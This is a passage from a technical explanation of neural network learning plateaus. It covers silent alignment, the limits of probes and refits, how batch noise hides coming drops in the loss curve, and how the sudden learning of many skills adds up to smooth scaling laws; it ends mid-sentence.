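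Depth also makes the order of learning more sensitive to the starting weights. With three layers, the waiting time is proportional to $1/(a_0 s)$, where $a_0$ is the starting weight and $s$ is the mode's strength. In this simplified model, a mode with half the strength of another but twice its starting weight would have the same waiting time. With two layers, the waiting time depends on the starting weight only through a logarithm, so strength usually determines the order.

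These waiting times also arise when the layers start unaligned. For random starting weights of scale $\alpha$, Jacot and colleagues show that the time to escape the first saddle grows like $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for two layers and like $\alpha^{-(D-2)}$ for $D > 2$ layers. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves the same growth rates for networks with one output and unwhitened inputs.

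Making a network extremely deep does not let gradient descent escape the plateau quickly, despite the $D-2$ in the denominator, because the best learning rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/D$. Saxe and colleagues calculated that, after adjusting for this, the extra delay from added layers levels off at an amount inversely proportional to the starting amplitude. They trained linear networks with up to 99 weight matrices to recognize handwritten digits, starting from an amplitude of 0.001 and tuning the learning rate for each depth, and the training times levelled off as predicted.

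### Larger starting weights

The waiting-time formulas suggest that starting with larger weights would avoid a plateau. In a wide network, this can change the kind of learning as well as its speed. Theorists call training rich when the internal features change substantially, and lazy when they stay close to their starting values. A lazy network can still fit its training data, because small changes to very many weights add up to a large change in the output. Its loss falls without the initial plateau.

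Jacot and colleagues explain the two regimes by what lies close to the starting point. They set the variance of the starting weights to $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the number of units in each hidden layer. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, a wide network starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. They trained four-layer networks with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. As width increased, the plateaus disappeared when $\gamma$ was less than 1 and grew longer when it was greater than 1. At $\gamma = 1$, plateaus still occurred, but they were about as long at a width of 100 as at 1,000.

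Networks that go through a plateau can end up generalizing better. In another experiment, the networks had to reconstruct a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. Networks in the lazy regime fitted the known entries, but their error on the missing ones was about as high as that of a model that always outputs zero, or higher. Networks that started near a saddle found a low-rank solution, and their test error approached zero.

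Some modes can start at a very small amplitude even when the individual weights are of ordinary size. Multiplying many random Gaussian matrices together greatly amplifies a few directions and shrinks most of the others almost to nothing. Saxe and colleagues found that training time grew with depth when they started from such matrices, even though they had scaled the weights to preserve the average size of a signal. The increase disappeared when they used random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a signal without shrinking it in any direction. Greater width can also help. Achour and colleagues reinterpret an earlier proof to show that a sufficiently wide deep linear network with standard Gaussian initialization never encounters a non-strict saddle.

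### Unbalanced layers

Large starting weights in only one of the two layers also remove the plateau, as in the earlier example. Since $a^2+b^2=\sqrt{\delta^2+4u^2}$, where $\delta = a^2-b^2$ is the constant difference between the layers, the equation for the amplitude becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2+4u^2}\,(s-u)$$

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a more general version that also tracks how the weights turn towards the right direction. For a mode of strength 1 that starts at one millionth, a balanced network ($\delta = 0$) takes 6.9 units of time to learn half of it. With $\delta = 0.01$ this takes about 3 units, and with $\delta = 1$ about 0.6.

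*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions for a broad range of imbalances in two-layer networks with many outputs. The solutions require whitened inputs and the same imbalance in every hidden direction. Very wide networks with a common type of random initialization approximately meet the second condition. When the layers are balanced and the starting weights already line up with the modes, the modes follow S-shaped curves. As the imbalance becomes very large, each mode instead approaches its full strength along a simple exponential curve, at the same rate for all modes, so the network no longer learns stronger modes first.

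An imbalanced network can start out lazy and become rich later. This happens when the network has different numbers of inputs and outputs and the wrong layer has the larger weights, so the network cannot fit the data without changing its features. The delay before it becomes rich depends on the size of the imbalance.

Balanced layers can also cause a plateau in a network that has already been trained. Suppose the network has learned a relationship and the task then reverses its sign. The two weights shrink together towards the saddle at zero and, in theory, never escape it. Dominé and colleagues note that simulated networks eventually escape because of rounding errors, but only after an extremely long delay. With unbalanced layers, the weights cannot both reach zero, and the network learns the reversed task without getting stuck.

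### Strengths that are close together

Modes with similar strengths can share a single drop, as in the earlier example with strengths 2 and 1.9, unless the starting weights are small enough. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, worked out how small the starting amplitude must be to keep the drops apart. For two-layer networks, it must become exponentially small as the strengths get closer together. The requirement is much less severe for networks with three or more layers.

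Suppose two modes have strengths 1.1 and 1, and their drops count as separate if the stronger mode reaches 90 per cent before the weaker one reaches 10 per cent. Solving the equation for each mode shows that a two-layer network would have to start from an amplitude below about $4\times10^{-21}$ to separate the drops, whereas a three-layer network could start from 0.00009, which corresponds to individual weights of about 0.045. Depth therefore lengthens the plateaus and makes the steps between them easier to distinguish. Gissin and colleagues conclude that shallow models can learn modes one at a time, but that this is difficult to see in practice.

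If a data set has many modes with closely spaced strengths, the steps in the loss can merge completely. Martin and colleagues analyzed the limit in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion, and the strengths fill a continuous range. If the starting weights are very small, the network has at time $t$ learned almost nothing of the modes weaker than $\tau\ln(1/\rho)/(2t)$, and essentially all of the stronger ones, provided it has enough hidden units. Here $\rho$ is roughly the square of the size of the starting weights. This threshold falls steadily during training. The loss stays on its initial plateau until the threshold reaches the strongest mode, then declines smoothly, because the network still learns each mode abruptly but the drops from thousands of modes overlap.

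Depth can change how fast the loss falls in such a smooth decline. Watanabe and colleagues studied networks whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, with the variances following a power law. A number $p$ describes how difficult the task is. It is low when much of the correct answer depends on directions in which the inputs hardly vary. After the initial escape, the loss falls as a power of the additional training time. For easy tasks, with $p$ above 1, the loss is proportional to $t^{-p}$ at every depth. For difficult ones, with $p$ below 1, it falls as

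$$L \propto t^{-pD/[1+p(D-1)]}$$

At $p = 0.4$, training for ten times as long after the escape divides the loss by about 2.5 in a network with one layer and by about 4.6 in a network with three. On difficult tasks, the network's weights keep growing overall as it learns the less variable directions. Larger weights speed up learning, especially in deeper networks. On easy tasks, the weights level off, so the advantage of depth stops growing.

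The improvement persists on difficult tasks when the starting weights are of standard size, but deeper networks need more input dimensions before the predicted rate appears. In an experiment based on a large collection of small images, for which $p$ was about 0.48, deeper linear networks reduced their loss faster. Adding layers can thus lengthen the initial plateau when the starting weights are small and still make the later decline steeper.

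## What changes inside a linear network while its loss is flat

The plateau-length formulas assume that the layers already use the same hidden direction for each mode. Random starting weights point in all directions, so a network that starts from them has to turn its weights as well as enlarge them. When the starting weights are small and the inputs are whitened, a two-layer linear network does most of the turning while its weights are still tiny and its loss has hardly changed. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

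### Turning first, growing later

Suppose a network has two whitened inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and the correct output is the first input, $x_1$. The network predicts $b(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$, so it needs to learn to ignore $x_2$. All three weights start at 0.001, and we measure time in units of $\tau$ as before.

The weights $a_1$ and $b$ speed up each other's growth, and both grow as $e^t$. The weight $a_2$ receives almost no gradient, because the network's output already contains almost none of $x_2$, so it stays at about 0.001. The hidden unit's input weights therefore turn towards $x_1$. They start 45 degrees away from the correct direction and are 20 degrees away at time 1, 8 degrees at time 2 and 3 degrees at time 3. By time 3 the loss has fallen by only 0.08 per cent, and the network does not half learn the task until time 6.9.

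If the weights started a thousand times smaller, the angles at times 1, 2 and 3 would be the same, but the half-learned time would double to 13.8. A smaller start lengthens the period of flat loss without slowing the change in the angles.

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs and hidden units. Let $v$ be the input direction that determines the correct answer, and $s$ the strength of that single mode. While the outputs are tiny, the remaining error is almost everything there is to learn, so the training equations reduce to

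$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} \approx s\,W_2^{T}v^{T}, \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} \approx s\,v^{T}W_1^{T}$$

Training changes the first layer only along $v$. For each hidden unit, let $a$ be the part of its input weights along $v$, and $b$ its output weight. Then $a$ grows at the rate $sb/\tau$ and $b$ at the rate $sa/\tau$, so their sum grows as $e^{st/\tau}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-st/\tau}$. After a few multiples of $\tau/s$, the two are nearly equal and much larger than the parts of the input weights perpendicular to $v$, which have not changed. Some units end up with input weights along $-v$ and a negative output weight, which has the same effect on the output.

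From then on the layers are aligned and balanced, so the mode follows the S-shaped curve that Saxe and colleagues derived for specially chosen starting weights. Atanasov and colleagues combined the two phases into one formula, in which a random start behaves like an aligned one with a suitable starting amplitude. The formula closely matched simulated networks with up to 784 inputs.

### The tangent kernel

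To follow the turning in networks of any kind, Atanasov and colleagues used the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it is the product of the two output gradients, summed over all the weights:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Under gradient flow, the prediction for $x$ changes at a rate proportional to a sum over the training examples, where each term is the example's remaining error times its kernel value with $x$. The size of the kernel determines how fast the predictions change, and its shape determines which kinds of error the network corrects fastest. In a lazy network, the kernel hardly changes during training.

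For a two-layer linear network with one output, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = x^{T}\left(W_1^{T}W_1 + |W_2|^2 I\right)x'$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Once the layers have aligned, the matrix in brackets is proportional to $vv^T + I$, so the network corrects errors along $v$ twice as fast as errors in any perpendicular direction. With $L$ weight matrices, the factor is $L$ instead of two. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) also predicts stronger alignment in deeper linear networks.

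Silent alignment means that the kernel takes on its final shape while it is still small, and afterwards changes only in size. If the shape settles before the loss falls, kernel regression with the final kernel should reproduce the trained network's predictions. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input by adding up the kernel values between that input and the training examples, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient.

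### Experiments and limits

The main experiments used nonlinear networks. In one, Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the correct answers levelled off at around time 50, but the loss and the size of the kernel did not begin to change until around time 300. Regression with the final kernel predicted the network's answers on test images well, unlike regression with the initial kernel. Alignment also levelled off first in a small convolutional network trained on 100 whitened photographs.

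If the inputs aren't whitened, the weights first turn towards the input pattern in the input-output correlation matrix, which generally differs from the direction the network finally needs. For example, suppose the correct answer depends equally on two uncorrelated inputs, but the first has four times the variance of the second. The first layer initially turns towards a direction 31 degrees away from the correct one. It has to turn again later, when the loss is already falling rather than flat. In experiments with partly whitened photographs, the less whitened the data was, the longer the kernel kept changing shape.

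If mode strengths vary widely, some of the turning can also happen after the loss starts to fall. The directions for a mode of strength $s$ settle in a time of about $\tau/s$, so the weakest mode must settle before the strongest starts to lower the loss if all the turning is to happen while the loss is flat. This is roughly true with strengths of 2 and 1 and starting amplitudes of one millionth, since the weaker mode's settling time is about 1 and the stronger mode is half learned at 3.63. If the weaker mode had a strength of 0.1, its directions would settle at a time of about 10, long after the first drop in the loss.

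In networks with three or more layers, smaller starting weights no longer separate the phase when the weights turn into alignment from the phase when they grow. They slow both in the same proportion, because the gradient for each layer contains the product of all the other layers. In simulations of linear networks with one output, alignment still came before the loss had halved. With ten outputs, alignment preceded the fall in loss less clearly in deep networks than in two-layer ones.

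It is unclear how much of this applies to large networks with ordinary starting weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measured the alignment between neighbouring layers in larger networks. The layers were not aligned at the start. Soon after training began, they aligned weakly in the strongest directions, but this alignment then faded.

### How much of the wait is turning

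Martin and colleagues proved that the directions line up before the loss changes in two-layer linear networks with many outputs. Their proof assumes whitened inputs, a hidden layer narrower than the input, and starting weights that are zero in the second layer and small and random in the first.

The speed of this turning depends on the gaps between strengths. The squared distance between the network's $k$ strongest directions and those of the data is zero when the two sets span the same space, and it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2(s_k - s_{k+1})t/\tau}$. This bound falls tenfold in $1.2\tau$ for strengths of 2 and 1, but takes $11.5\tau$ for strengths of 1.1 and 1. When the strengths fill a continuous range, the distance has only been proven to shrink at least as fast as $1/t$.

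Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the time the weights take to turn in the right direction. A network with well-separated strengths therefore spends most of a long plateau enlarging weights that already point the right way. Because their direction settles early, the size of the weights is a better predictor of when the loss will drop.

Martin and colleagues call the loss alone "a poor clock" for feature learning. They warn that engineers who choose the learning rate based on the loss may disturb the alignment without noticing.

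### Whether this is a hidden capability

In the example with one hidden unit, the correct answer for $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ is 1, but at time 3 the network answers 0.0004. The network has made latent progress but does not yet have the capability, so a test that marks numerical answers would show almost no improvement, just as the loss does.

The result can be different if the test ignores the size of the output, because the network may already have the capability while the loss barely reflects it. Suppose the test uses only the sign of the output to check whether the network can tell if $x_1$ is positive. With normally distributed inputs, the network would be right 75 per cent of the time at the start and 98 per cent at time 3. Similarly, in the earlier example with animals and plants, the network may have learned only 0.8 per cent of the difference between the canary and the salmon. It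 would then estimate the chance of flying at about 0.504 for the canary and 0.496 for the salmon. Those estimates are poor, but they would be enough to pass a test of which animal is more likely to fly.

Another possible objection is that failing a test proves little if a small change would make the network pass. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish between eliciting a capability that a language model already has and teaching it a new one. They point out that a model can behave the same way whether a capability is latent or absent. The distinction matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability.

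The proposed measure is the amount of useful information a model absorbs during further training. It is the sum of the model's losses on each new training example, taken just before it learns from that example, minus the loss the final model would have on the same number of unseen examples. According to *Bits That Count*, elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

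By this standard, the objection has some merit on the first plateau. At time 3 in the example, multiplying the output by a single number, about 2,500, gives $x_1 + 0.05x_2$, which is nearly correct. At the start of training, no multiplier would remove more than half of the error, because the network gives both inputs equal weight.

Rescaling works much less well when there are several modes. With strengths of 2 and 1, the amplitudes at time 2 are about 0.003 and 0.00005. A multiplier that brings the stronger mode to full strength leaves the weaker one at 4 per cent of its full strength. On the second plateau, the network has already learned the stronger mode, so enlarging all the weights would ruin that mode before the weaker one became useful. Each mode would need its own multiplier, and finding the right ones would require examples of correct answers, which makes it hard to say whether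 the ability was drawn out or taught.

### Why a refit needs a size limit

A refit, which trains a new output layer on frozen internal features, seems like a fairer way to test what those features could support. It works in the example with one hidden unit, where the lowest squared error that any output weight can achieve falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0025 at time 3. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.

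Adding a second hidden unit makes this measurement useless. Give the new unit input weights of 0.001 and −0.001 and an output weight of 0.001. Before any training, the two hidden activities are

$$h_1 = 0.001\,(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = 0.001\,(x_1-x_2)$$

and $500h_1 + 500h_2$ is exactly $x_1$. A refit therefore solves the task perfectly using an untrained network. The same happens whenever the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and its weight matrix has full rank, meaning that no input direction is lost. The new output layer can then undo the first layer and compute any linear function of the inputs.

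However, a perfect refit needs very large weights. The size of the new output layer, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, must be 707 at the start, 35 at time 3 and 13 at time 4. If the size is limited to 10, the refit error shows progress that the unrestricted refit error does not show.

| Time | Network's own squared error | Refit error, no limit | Refit error, size at most 10 | Share of hidden variance due to $x_1$ |
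|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.972 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.802 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.513 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.053 | >99.9% |

Between times 0 and 4, the size-limited refit error falls by about 95 per cent, while the network's own error falls by about 1 per cent. The network is half trained at time 6.6.

With a fixed limit, the refit improves when the hidden features grow as well as when they turn. If every first-layer weight were ten times larger, the limited refit would improve even though the features pointed in the same directions. Rescaling the hidden activities to a fixed total variance before the refit makes it measure turning alone. In this example, the size needed for a perfect refit then falls only from 1.41 to 1. With 100 inputs that the untrained hidden layer represents equally strongly, it would fall from 10 to 1.

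Another option is to limit the number of examples in the refit. Atanasov and colleagues calculated that an output layer trained on aligned features makes smaller errors after a few examples when the new task resembles the one the network is learning. But they also found a version of the trap for the tangent kernel. If a linear network with more inputs than examples starts from very small weights and trains on whitened data, kernel regression on its own training examples gives the same final function throughout training, including at the start.

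The problem also affects nonlinear networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated data from two hidden variables and tried to read them from a network's features with a linear output layer. With about 100 hidden units, this worked almost perfectly even when the network was untrained. They therefore also measured how much of the features' variance the two variables could explain linearly. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the two variables explained about 20 per cent without training and 78 per cent after ordinary training. This rose to 99 per cent when training also penalized large weights, probably because reading a variable from a weak feature requires large output weights.

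Researchers often call such a fitted output layer a probe, and have long known that it can learn a task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed also training each probe on an artificial task that the features could not help with. If the probe does as well on the artificial task as on the real one, we can infer little about the features from its success.

Testing an untrained copy of the network is another useful control. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, could read chemical properties such as drug-likeness from the features of a network that designs molecules. An untrained network with the same architecture gave almost identical results, because its inputs already contained the information. Kumar's refits, described earlier, do not have this problem. Their error started at 0.829, so the untrained features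 could not solve the task.

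## When a loss curve reveals a coming drop, and when noise or averaging hides it

A loss monitor takes less compute than a refit, but it can only raise an alarm once the loss has fallen noticeably, and much of the wait may be over by then. For a deep linear network, we can use the growth equations of Saxe and colleagues to calculate how much of the wait is over. All the lead times in this section are calculated this way, not measured in training runs. Each is the time from the alarm until the network has half learned the mode, in units of $\tau$ as before.

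### Lead time without noise

Take a two-layer network with a single mode of strength $s$. On the plateau, as in the earlier example, its loss is about $su$ below the starting value of $\tfrac12 s^2$, and $u$ grows exponentially:

$$\tfrac12 s^2 - L(t) \approx s\,u(t) \approx s\,u_0\,e^{2st/\tau}$$

The loss looks flat on an ordinary chart because this fall is tiny compared with $\tfrac12 s^2$. But plotted on a logarithmic scale, the size of the fall follows a straight line throughout the plateau.

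Suppose the strength is 1 and the amplitude starts at one millionth. The loss is below its plateau value by 0.0000074 at time 1, 0.000055 at time 2 and 0.0004 at time 3. This gap grows by a factor of 7.4, or $e^2$, per unit of time, which implies a strength of 1. Extrapolating this growth until the gap would equal $s^2$ gives a time of 6.91, which is when the network has half learned the mode. With a noiseless loss curve, one could forecast the drop long before it was visible on an ordinary chart.

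A monitor with a fixed threshold gives less warning. Suppose it raises an alarm when the loss is 1 per cent below the plateau. The amplitude is then about $0.005s$, and the remaining time until it reaches $s/2$ is

$$\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u}{u} \approx \frac{2.65\,\tau}{s}$$

The lead time in this formula does not depend on the starting amplitude. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but leave the lead time unchanged, so the alarm comes after a larger fraction of the wait has passed. A more sensitive threshold lengthens the lead time only a little. An alarm triggered by a 0.1 per cent fall in the loss would give a lead time of $3.8\,\tau/s$.

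| Weight matrices | Starting amplitude | Time of 1% alarm | Time until half learned | Lead time | Share of wait already over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one millionth | 4.3 | 6.9 | 2.65 | 62% |
| 2 | one trillionth | 11.2 | 13.8 | 2.65 | 81% |
| 3 | one millionth | 94.2 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 4 | one millionth | 493.0 | 499.7 | 6.8 | 99% |

The table is for a mode of strength 1. With more layers, the lead time is longer but is a much smaller share of the wait.

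Forecasting is also harder in a three-layer network because the growth rate increases during the plateau, so the line on the logarithmic plot bends upwards. Extending it as a straight line from halfway through the plateau would predict the drop about 200 units of time later, when it is actually about 50 away. For three layers, the correct quantity to plot is one over the cube root of the fall in loss, which decreases in a straight line and approaches zero near the time of the drop. An observer would have to know which formula applied before trusting the forecast.

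With several modes, the loss gives little information about the weaker ones until the network has learned the stronger ones. In the earlier example with strengths 2 and 1, nearly all of the tiny fall on the first plateau comes from the stronger mode. On the second plateau, the end of the first drop overlaps with the beginning of the next. The loss is flattest at about time 4.6, then begins to fall faster. Without noise, a monitor would detect this acceleration about 2.3 time units before the network had half learned the weaker mode.

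### How much batch noise hides

We can estimate how much the loss fluctuates between random batches using the setting of Corlouer and colleagues, in which every batch contains fresh, normally distributed inputs. If the network has one mode left to learn, its loss on a single example is $\tfrac12(s-u)^2z^2$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The standard deviation of this loss is $\sqrt2$ times its mean. Averaging over $N$ examples reduces this ratio to $\sqrt{2/N}$, which is 6.25 per cent for a batch of 512. A 1 per cent fall in the loss would therefore be too small to distinguish from the noise.

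A common convention is to take a change seriously when it exceeds three standard errors. The fall in the loss is about $2u/s$ of its plateau value, so the monitor can detect the mode once

$$\frac{u}{s} \gtrsim \frac{3}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

For a single batch of 512, this means an amplitude of about 10 per cent of the mode's strength.

Averaging over several steps increases $N$. For example, *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion (2026)* plots each loss as the average of the current value and the previous 24, then averages the curves from several runs. The 25-step average reduces the noise by a factor of five. But averaging over runs can blur a sudden drop if it happens at a different time in each run.

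A longer average can be worse because it includes older values from before the loss had fallen as far. In a two-layer network, the best length for a simple trailing average is about $0.63\,\tau/s$. The next table assumes a mode of strength 1, a batch size of 512, a learning rate of 0.001, and a plateau value known exactly.

| Steps averaged | Three standard errors, as a share of the loss | Lead time | Lead time in steps |
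|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 1.1 | 1,100 |
| 25 | 3.8% | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| 630 | 0.75% | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.42% | 2.4 | 2,400 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred steps. The lead time depends on the logarithm of the smallest detectable amplitude, so a hundred times as many examples adds only about $1.15\,\tau/s$, even ignoring the delay from averaging.

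The lead time depends logarithmically on the alarm threshold, so raising the threshold to avoid false alarms shortens it only slightly. If the monitor checked the loss of each batch separately, the loss would fall three standard errors below the plateau by chance several times in 6,900 steps. In a run that had already converged, each of these alarms would be false. Requiring five standard errors would almost eliminate them and would shorten the lead time by about $0.26\,\tau/s$, or 260 steps in this example.

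Getting a warning halfway through the wait is much harder. In the two-layer network, the loss has fallen by 0.2 per cent by then, and detecting this would take about 4.5 million fresh examples, more than the 3.5 million in the whole plateau. In a three-layer network starting at the same amplitude, the loss has fallen by less than 0.002 per cent halfway through, and detecting this would take about 70 billion examples.

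These estimates apply only to the loss on fresh batches. If engineers evaluate every checkpoint on the same examples, much of the noise cancels, because an unusually hard example is equally hard each time. With a single mode it cancels completely, since every example's loss is proportional to $(s-u)^2$. A fall of 0.1 per cent would then be easy to see. Real networks have other sources of variation, and engineers usually evaluate held-out data less often than they record the training loss.

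The size of the noise is also easy to measure. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data (2025)* recorded the losses of 200 large batches and found that their standard deviation fell sharply as batch size increased.

Capability tests are also noisy, which makes it harder to tell when the event the monitor should predict has occurred. *Signal and Noise (2025)* shows that the scores of a language model with a billion parameters vary between checkpoints much more on some tests than on others. The variation among the last few checkpoints of one run predicted well how much scores varied between runs with different starting weights ($R^2$ of 0.82, where 1 is perfect) and between runs with different data orders (0.86). Engineers can therefore estimate a test's noise without repeating the whole run.

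### The effect of noise on the network itself

Random batches also disturb the weights, but on a plateau this matters less than the noise in the loss. Corlouer and colleagues derived a formula for the disturbance to each mode, assuming aligned and balanced layers. For two layers and no random errors in the training answers, its variance per unit of time is

$$D = \frac{8\eta}{b}\,(s-u)^2u^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ the batch size. The disturbance shrinks with the amplitude, so the mode keeps growing at almost the usual rate. With the settings in the last table, random batches would change the amplitude by only about 1 per cent over the entire plateau. The progress itself is therefore very regular, even though the monitor can't see it.

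The formula suggests another possible signal, the peak in the disturbance, but it comes too late to warn of the drop. The disturbance peaks before the network has fully learned the mode, and in simulations of four-layer networks, the predicted peaks matched the times when the modes were rising. For two layers, the peak occurs when $u = s/2$, so its lead time is zero by the definition used here. Measuring it also requires knowing the mode in advance and computing how gradients vary between examples.

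### Modes that make up little of the loss

So far, the mode has accounted for the whole loss. If the mode accounts for only part of the loss, the network must learn more of the mode before the total loss falls by 1 per cent.

| Mode's share of the plateau loss | Lead time of a 1% alarm, in units of $\tau/s$ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.65 |
| 50% | 2.30 |
| 10% | 1.46 |
| 2% | 0.44 |
| 1.33% | 0 |
| below 1% | no alarm |

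A mode that makes up less than 1 per cent of the loss can go from absent to complete without triggering the alarm. Lowering the threshold requires many more examples, because detecting a share half as large takes four times as many. For a mode that makes up a thousandth of the loss, even confirming that the network has completely learned it would take about 18 million examples, assuming the loss varies between examples as much as before. Over those 35,000 batches of 512, other changes in the network would probably move the loss by more than this mode does.

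Rare skills have a small share and also develop slowly, as Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, showed. In their model, each example requires exactly one skill, and skill $k$ appears in a fraction $p_k$ of the examples. Each skill follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a two-layer linear network, except that growth is slower by a factor of $p_k$:

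$$L = \sum_k p_k\,\tfrac12(s-u_k)^2, \qquad \tau\frac{du_k}{dt} = 2p_k u_k(s-u_k)$$

Suppose a skill of strength 1 appears in one example out of a thousand and its amplitude starts at one millionth. The network takes about 6,900 units of time to half learn the skill, compared with 6.9 if it appeared in every example. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2,200 units. Learning the skill fully lowers the total loss by only 0.0005, so a monitor that tracks total loss could miss it.

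### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

In natural data, a few skills are common and many are rare. Nam and colleagues modeled this with a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When the data and the number of skills in the model are effectively unlimited, the total loss falls approximately as $t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, without visible steps.

The formulas show that the steps disappear because later drops overlap and each is a smaller part of the remaining loss. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and starting amplitudes of one millionth, the drops overlap after about the sixth skill, when the gap between one skill's half-learned time and the next becomes shorter than the time a skill takes to rise. The $k$th skill makes up about $\alpha/k$ of the loss from skills the network has not yet learned, which is 6 per cent for the tenth skill and 0.6 per cent for the hundredth. From about the sixtieth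 skill on, no single skill could trigger a 1 per cent alarm.

Nam and colleagues built the skills into their model in advance, but a real network has to learn them. To test whether the equation still worked in that case, they trained a two-layer nonlinear network on five tasks. Part of the input named the task, and the correct answer depended on whether three particular bits out of 32 contained an odd or even number of ones. The network had to learn which three bits mattered for each task. Trained on one task alone, it learned about 22 times more slowly than the model. After adjusting the model for this delay, they could predict when the network would learn each of the five tasks. The same approach worked for a transformer. However, the tasks shared no reasoning steps, so learning one could not directly provide part of the solution to another.

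Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without building in the skills. They studied two-layer nonlinear networks trained to reproduce a sum of many functions, each of which depends on a different input direction. The network learns almost nothing about a direction until shortly before a particular time, then learns nearly all of it. If the size of the $p$th function is proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above one half, the total loss still follows a smooth power law. For $\beta = 1$, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to training time. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, perpendicular directions, very small starting weights, and functions each hard enough to cause a plateau.

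In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much smoother the total loss can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on 64 tasks. Each task was to say whether two particular bits, chosen from 32, were different. Another 32 bits were irrelevant. Each task's frequency was proportional to one over its rank, so the most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest.

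The loss on each task dropped suddenly, but at different times, while the weighted average fell smoothly. The transition in the average was 22.6 times as broad as in the median task. By step 13,500, the network answered every task perfectly. The rarest task made up only 0.33 per cent of the data, so going from guessing to perfect answers on it would reduce the average loss by only about a three-hundredth of its starting value.

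The model generally learned more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four more runs with different starting weights or different assignments of frequencies to tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Task frequency can therefore give a rough guess about the learning order, but not a precise forecast.

Language models of a practical size also show evidence of this effect. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. Most of the improvement on a token came in a limited period, with a plateau before and after. Across three independent runs, the loss on the same token tended to drop at a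 similar time.

To find out what determines the shape of the loss curve, they replaced each drop with a copy of one average drop and kept only the timing. The sum of these copies still closely matched the rate at which the actual loss fell. They found the same when they compared models trained on different amounts of data and models of different sizes, up to about six billion parameters. The timing of the drops therefore explains most of the curve's shape.

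The result is weaker evidence about how sudden each drop is. Token losses are noisy, and a fitted S-shaped curve has that shape whatever the shape of the actual drop. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve as a simple way to extract the main drop, without claiming that the loss follows it exactly. A drop in one token's loss also doesn't necessarily show a new capability, because the model might predict the word better after learning a skill, a fact or a common phrase.

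Researchers who know in advance which capability to look for can measure it separately from the loss. Barez and colleagues describe tracking a targeted measure at every checkpoint and repeating runs with different random seeds to see whether a sudden change is consistent across them.

Separating the loss by task may still not separate the skills. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues combined two conditions in each of 32 tasks. The answer was 1 unless both conditions were true, and one of the conditions was shared with other tasks. On one task, the network learned the task's own condition by about step 750 but did not fully learn the shared one until about step 12,550. In between, the loss stayed near half a bit, the lowest possible for a network that has learned only one condition. That condition determines the answer half the time, and otherwise 0 and 1 are equally likely. The task's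 loss therefore dropped twice, once for each condition. They report this pattern for a single task in a single run.

### Splitting the loss by example and weight direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method for finding such skills without naming them first. POLCA divides the change in an example's loss among different directions in which the weights moved, rather than measuring only the total change.

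The method first builds a set of directions. At regular checkpoints, it adds the direction in which the loss has the highest curvature, choosing only from directions perpendicular to those already in the set. It then discards directions along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since these may reflect oscillation instead of learning.

For each example $x$ and direction $b$, it estimates how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along $b$:

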